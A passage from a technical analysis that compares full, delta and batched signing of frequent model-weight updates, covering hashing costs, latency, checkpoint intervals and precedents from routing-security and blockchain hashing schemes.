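The operator sends deltas to the machines under every strategy, including full re-signing. In this section, delta signing means signing records without a result digest, and batched signing means the periodic form, in which machines use each update as soon as it arrives.

| Quantity | Full re-signing | Delta signing | Batched, periodic form |
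|---|---|---|---|
| Data the signer hashes a day | *uS* | *uD* | *uS/k* |
| Data all machines hash a day | *muS* | *muD* | *muS/k* |
| Data sent to all machines a day | *muD* | *muD* | *muD* |
| Storage for a day's signed data | *uS* | *uD* | *uS/k* |
| Signatures a day | *u* | *u* | *u/k* |
| Time until an update is usable | 2*S/h* + *D/n* | 2*D/h* + *D/n* | *D/n*, but without a signature |
| Data to hash after missing *g* updates | *S* | *gD* or *S*, whichever is smaller | *S* |

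The delay includes a factor of two because the signer hashes the data before sending it and the machine hashes it again on arrival. The tree form of batched signing needs only *u/k* signatures, like the periodic form, but requires as much hashing as full re-signing.

For the example deployment, the formulas give these results:

| | Full re-signing | Delta signing | Hourly signing |
|---|---|---|---|
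| Data hashed per machine a day | 20.16 TB | 605 GB | 3.36 TB |
| Hashing time per machine a day | 10,080 seconds | 302 seconds | 1,680 seconds |
| Hashing time for 100 machines | 280 hours | 8.4 hours | 47 hours |
| Time until an update is usable | 144 seconds | 8.4 seconds | 4.2 seconds, then up to 50 minutes unsigned |

At 12.7 GB/s, the fastest rate in the Sigstore developers' tests, the daily hashing time per machine falls to 26 minutes for full re-signing, 48 seconds for delta signing and 4.4 minutes for batched checkpoint signing. The ratios between the strategies stay the same.

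The 280 hours of full re-signing amount to 12% of the fleet's time, but the hashing needs only one processor core per machine, at about 2 GB/s. If each machine has 48 cores, full re-signing uses about 0.2% of the fleet's processor capacity, and it doesn't use the GPUs that run the model. For most operators, the 144-second delay will matter more than the processor time.

The formulas leave out the fixed overhead of verifying each signature. In Sigstore's test on an 8 KB model, verification took 0.6 seconds, nearly all of it overhead. At 144 verifications a day, this adds 86 seconds per machine, which is under 1% of the hashing time for full re-signing but 29% of the hashing time for delta signing. For deltas smaller than 1.2 GB, the overhead would exceed the hashing time, so an operator with small updates would do better to keep the verifier running than to restart it each time.

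They also leave out how much making deltas slows training. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a GPT-2 model on eight GPUs. Compressing the differences between states slowed training by 13% to 57%, and the slowdown was largest when compression was most frequent. Making a delta every 10 minutes would slow training far less, because many training steps run in that time.

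Using deltas also takes extra memory. *AReaL-DTE* notes that ROSE keeps the previous parameters and that slime, an open-source RL framework, keeps complete checkpoint copies to build and apply deltas. The extra memory doesn't change the ranking here, since all three strategies send deltas.

### Slow and fast networks

Whether hashing causes a noticeable delay depends on the network. Miahi and Belilovsky cite an RL run on machines around the world in which sending a 62 GB model took 14 minutes on average. Hashing 62 GB at the illustrative rate takes 31 seconds, so a whole-model check would have added less than 4% to the transfer time.

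Inside a data centre, hashing can take far longer than the transfer. Hu and colleagues list a system from Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, that delivers a model of about 1 TB in 20 seconds or less. They took this figure from public documentation and did not measure it. One machine would need 500 seconds to hash 1 TB. Eight machines sharing the work would need 63 seconds, about three times as long as the transfer.

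Miahi and Belilovsky's machines had connections of about 400 Mbit/s, or 0.05 GB/s. At that speed, a full copy of the example model takes 47 minutes to arrive, so the operator could not send one every 10 minutes. A 4.2 GB delta takes 84 seconds. With the delta, an update becomes usable after 224 seconds under full re-signing and 88 seconds under delta signing. Delta signing is therefore 2.5 times as fast on this network, compared with 17 times as fast on the 1 GB/s network.

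Compression helps only on the slower network. Miahi and Belilovsky measured their default compression program, which compresses at 534 MB/s on one processor core and decompresses at 851 MB/s. At those speeds, compressing and decompressing the example delta takes about 13 seconds, six times as long as hashing it. Shrinking the delta to 2.3 GB saves 38 seconds of transfer at 400 Mbit/s but only about two seconds at 1 GB/s.

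### A nightly fine-tune and an hourly adapter

In the second deployment, the operator fine-tunes the 140 GB model once a night, changing every parameter. The delta is 53 GB if it compresses as well as the best case measured for successive training checkpoints, but could approach 140 GB if it doesn't. In the third deployment, the operator freezes the 140 GB model and trains a 200 MB adapter every hour.

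| Hashing time per machine a day | Full re-signing | Delta signing | Batched, periodic form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example deployment | 10,080 seconds | 302 seconds | 1,680 seconds (hourly signature) |
| Nightly fine-tune | 70 seconds | 27 to 70 seconds | 10 seconds on average (weekly signature) |
| Hourly adapter, base hashed every time | 1,682 seconds | not needed | 70 seconds (daily signature) |
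| Hourly adapter, base digest reused | 2.4 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 0.1 seconds (daily signature) |

For the nightly fine-tune, full re-signing is the best choice. It takes each machine at most 43 seconds more a day than delta signing and proves that the resulting model is complete. Adding a result digest to the delta record would provide the same proof, but the machine would then hash 193 GB, more than under full re-signing. A machine that has missed two nights saves no data by downloading deltas, because the three it needs total 159 GB.

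Weekly signing saves each machine one minute a day but leaves six of every seven models unsigned. An operator who has just spent hours on a fine-tune has little reason to skip the signature to save a minute.

For the adapter, full re-signing and delta signing are almost the same. A manifest that lists the base's unchanged digest and the adapter's new one contains what an adapter record needs, if it also covers the configuration. Either way, the machine hashes 200 MB in 0.1 seconds. It hashes the base when loading it, and again only after a restart or to check for memory faults. Batching would save about two seconds a day.

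Catch-up doesn't separate the strategies either, because a returning machine needs only the latest adapter.

### Where the ranking changes

The hashing rate never changes the order of the strategies, but it determines which ones can keep up. A machine needs a rate of at least 0.23 GB/s to hash 140 GB within 10 minutes, but only 0.007 GB/s to hash a delta in that time. The machine with two virtual processors in Sigstore's tests could verify every delta, at 36 seconds each, or one complete state an hour, but not every complete state.

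An operator might instead require each update to be usable within a minute. Full re-signing meets that target only if hashing runs faster than 5 GB/s, slightly more than one core achieves with BLAKE3. Delta signing meets it at 0.15 GB/s.

The share of changed parameters does change the order. An uncompressed delta takes six bytes per changed parameter, so if a share *p* of the 70 billion parameters changes,

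*D* = 420 GB × *p*

Delta signing hashes less data than batched signing when *D* is smaller than *S/k*. With hourly signatures, the two methods hash the same amount when the changed share is 5.6%.

| Changed share | Delta size | Delta signing, hashing per machine a day | Deltas that equal a full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.42 GB | 30 seconds | 333 |
| 1% | 4.2 GB | 302 seconds | 33 |
| 5.6% | 23.3 GB | 1,680 seconds | 6 |
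| 33% | 140 GB | 10,080 seconds | 1 |

Real systems can reach the 5.6% crossover. In Miahi and Belilovsky's set-up with four trainers, between 4.3% and 6.1% of the values changed from one merged state to the next. For such a model, delta signing would have little advantage over hourly signing except that it protects every update.

When a third of the model's values change, the delta is as large as the model, because each changed value's position takes up twice as much space as the value itself. The threshold is much higher for data that changes in blocks, because a block, such as an embedding row, needs only one position for all its data. *Extending the OpenCHK Model with Advanced Checkpoint Features* (2020), a paper on scientific computing, reports that saving only changed blocks reduces checkpointing overhead as long as less than 95% of the data changes.

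The update interval matters most for full re-signing. Hashing takes all of a machine's available time if updates arrive every 70 seconds, and 1% if they arrive about every two hours. For services that update as rarely as Composer, delta signing saves too little to justify its extra records and weaker guarantee.

Hourly signing can take less time per day than delta signing when updates are very frequent. It takes 1,680 seconds a day regardless of the number of updates. If each update changes 1% of the parameters, delta signing reaches the same total at 800 updates a day, or one every 108 seconds. In practice, the crossover would probably come at a shorter interval, since an update after less training changes fewer parameters.

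### Signed deltas with periodic full checkpoints

With delta signing in the example deployment, nobody verifies the resulting model, and a returning machine may need a long chain of deltas. The operator can address both problems by also signing a full checkpoint after every *c* updates. Miahi and Belilovsky's live system does this with *c* = 50.

The signer then hashes and stores *uD* + *uS/c* a day. A new machine downloads the latest checkpoint and up to *c* − 1 deltas, so its largest download is *S* + (*c* − 1)*D*.

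| Updates between full checkpoints | Time between them | Signer's hashing a day | New storage a day | Largest download for a new machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 hour | 1,982 seconds | 4.0 TB | 161 GB |
| 12 | 2 hours | 1,142 seconds | 2.3 TB | 186 GB |
| 30 | 5 hours | 638 seconds | 1.3 TB | 262 GB |
| 50 | 8.3 hours | 504 seconds | 1.0 TB | 346 GB |
| 144 | 1 day | 372 seconds | 0.7 TB | 741 GB |

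Frequent checkpoints increase the trainer's uploads, and rare ones increase the downloads of new machines. Suppose *r* machines a day need a full copy. The trainer uploads *uS/c* in checkpoints, and the new machines together download an average of *r*(*c* − 1)*D*/2 in additional deltas. The sum is smallest when

*c* = √(2*uS/rD*)

If 10 machines a day need a full copy, the best interval is 31 updates, or about five hours. If all 100 do, the best interval is 10 updates. The formula weights a byte uploaded by the trainer the same as a byte downloaded by a machine, so the interval should be longer if the trainer's bandwidth is scarcer.

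By this formula, Miahi and Belilovsky's interval of 50 would be best if a machine somewhere in their network needed a full copy about once an hour, which seems plausible for a network of volunteers. They describe the number as a balance between start-up time and the load on the trainer, and don't derive it from a formula.

Yao and colleagues derive a similar rule for training jobs that restart from a full checkpoint and a series of deltas after a crash. Their model also optimises how many deltas to write to storage at once. If that number is fixed at one, their rule has the same square root, with the time between crashes in place of the time between new machines. They measured the wasted time at four frequencies of full checkpoints, using the best batch size for each. Settings half and 2.5 times the best one wasted 23% and 26% more time, respectively. An operator therefore needs only a rough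 estimate of *r*.

Uploading the full checkpoint need not delay the deltas. In Miahi and Belilovsky's protocol, the trainer publishes the delta first and uploads the full copy in the background. Separate markers show when each upload is complete, and new machines use the previous checkpoint until the next one is ready. At 400 Mbit/s, the example checkpoint would take 47 minutes to upload, and the trainer would publish four more deltas in that time. Machines in this protocol also download each delta while applying the previous one, which shortens recovery by about 30%.

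### Choosing between deltas and a full copy

Routing security has a precedent for this combination. Networks use the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a collection of signed certificates and records, to check which networks may announce which internet addresses. *The RPKI Repository Delta Protocol (RRDP)* (Bruijnzeels, Muravskiy and colleagues, 2017) specifies how servers distribute changes to this collection.

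The server publishes a short file with the current serial number, links to a complete snapshot and recent deltas, and a hash of each linked file. A client that has every delta since its last serial number applies them in order. If a delta is missing or fails its hash check, the client downloads the snapshot instead. The server must drop older deltas once the deltas' total size would exceed the snapshot's. This is the same limit as the break-even at the 34th delta in the example deployment.

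RRDP servers create a new snapshot for every update. A model operator who publishes one only every 30 updates needs a different limit, because a machine that takes the full copy must also download the deltas issued since. If there have been *j* of them, the machine should use deltas alone when

*gD* < *S* + *jD*

In the example deployment, *g* can therefore exceed *j* by up to 33 before the full copy becomes the smaller download. A machine that missed 40 updates, 10 of them since the last checkpoint, would download 168 GB using only deltas, or 182 GB using the full copy and the 10 deltas that followed it. Since *j* can reach 29, the operator should keep the latest 62 deltas (29 + 33).

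If an RRDP server loses the record of its history, it simply starts a new session with a random identifier, and every client then downloads the snapshot. For the example fleet, each new session would require 14 TB of downloads. Base digests require less downloading because only machines whose state doesn't belong to the new history need a full copy.

*Check-N-Run* compares consecutive deltas, which cover one interval each, with cumulative deltas, which merge every change since the last full checkpoint. Consecutive deltas suit machines that apply every update to a model in service, while cumulative deltas suit recovery, because a machine needs only the full checkpoint and the latest delta. In one of Meta's largest recommendation models, about 26% of the parameters changed in any 30 minutes, so four consecutive deltas together would be larger than the model. A cumulative delta would have reached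 only 52% of the model's size after 11 billion training records.

Cumulative deltas keep growing, so Check-N-Run uses past sizes to decide when to make a new full checkpoint. Suppose there have been *i* cumulative deltas since the last one, with sizes *S*₁ to *S*ᵢ as fractions of the model. The system compares two estimates for the next *i* + 1 intervals:

- With a new full checkpoint, the sizes should follow the same pattern as before, for a total of 1 + *S*₁ + … + *S*ᵢ.
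- Without one, each new delta will be at least as large as the latest, for a total of at least (*i* + 1)*S*ᵢ.

It makes a full checkpoint when the first total is no larger than the second. If the example model's changes accumulate as in Miahi and Belilovsky's measurements, this happens after roughly 40 updates, close to the 31 from the square-root formula. The estimate of 40 extrapolates slightly beyond their data.

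*Erik Synchronization Protocol for RPKI* (2025) proposes Merkle trees for synchronising the same routing data. With a tree over a model's chunks, a returning machine could compare digests and fetch only the chunks that differ, without a chain of deltas. This would work well for updates confined to a few chunks, but not for scattered updates, which change every chunk.

### Adding a digest of the whole model

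The full checkpoints let new machines start from a verified state. For running machines, the operator can add an hourly result digest, as described under delta signing. Each machine then hashes for 1,982 seconds (33 minutes) a day. Together, all 100 machines hash for 55 hours a day, compared with 280 under full re-signing.

Computing the result digest takes the signer 70 seconds. To avoid delaying every sixth update, the operator can sign the delta's record first, then sign a separate record containing the result digest. This adds 24 signatures a day, and every update still becomes usable after 8.4 seconds.

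Putting an ordinary result digest in every record would close the hourly gap, but each machine would then hash slightly more than under full re-signing. A digest that the signer can update with little computation would avoid this. The blockchain Solana uses one for its database of accounts. *Homomorphic Hashing of Account State* (Prumo, Cesena and colleagues, 2024) proposes a lattice-based hash that lets every block include a digest of all accounts, not only those it changed. The proposal lists two implementations, Agave and Firedancer. *Snapshots use Accounts Lattice Hash* (Prumo, 2025) extends the hash to complete snapshots, replacing a Merkle-tree calculation over all accounts.

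An older mechanism hashed the accounts gradually. According to Anza's *Epoch Accounts Hash*, a rent-collection routine rewrote every account at least once in each period, or epoch, even if the account hadn't changed. The hash for each time slot then included the accounts rewritten in that slot. A serving machine that rechecks a sixth of its chunks in every interval checks a model gradually in much the same way.

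Solana's accounts resemble a recommender system's embedding rows, because each change affects a few complete entries. Like LtHash, the method doesn't suit the example deployment's scattered updates.

If each update instead changes one of the model's 80 layers, the signer hashes the new 1.75 GB once as a delta and once to update a chunk tree, which takes 252 seconds a day in total. Each of the 144 records can then include a digest of the whole model, which would take 10,080 seconds a day with full re-signing. A machine that combines a checkpoint with deltas from an untrusted cache can verify any state, not only every sixth one. The machine must still recheck its unchanged chunks, which takes 1,680 seconds a day if it covers the whole model every hour, so the signer gets most of the saving.

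The table compares the strategies for the example deployment with scattered updates. In the combined strategy, the operator signs every delta, a result digest every hour and a full checkpoint every five hours. For auditability, the table assumes that the operator keeps the signed records.

| | Full re-signing | Delta signing, no result digest | Hourly periodic signing | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
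| Hashing per machine a day | 2.8 hours | 5 minutes | 28 minutes | 33 minutes |
| New storage a day | 20 TB | 0.6 TB, plus full copies for new machines | 3.4 TB | 1.3 TB |
| Signatures a day | 144 | 144 | 24 | about 170 |
| Time until an update is usable | 2.4 minutes | 8.4 seconds | 4.2 seconds, but unsigned | 8.4 seconds |
| Integrity and origin | every state | every delta | one state an hour | every delta, and one state an hour |
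| Completeness | every state, before use | only if each machine applies every delta correctly | one state an hour | one state an hour |
| Freshness | needs a short-lived statement | needs a short-lived statement | needs a short-lived statement | needs a short-lived statement |
| Auditability | every state | every change, but not the resulting states | one state an hour | every change, and one resulting state an hour |
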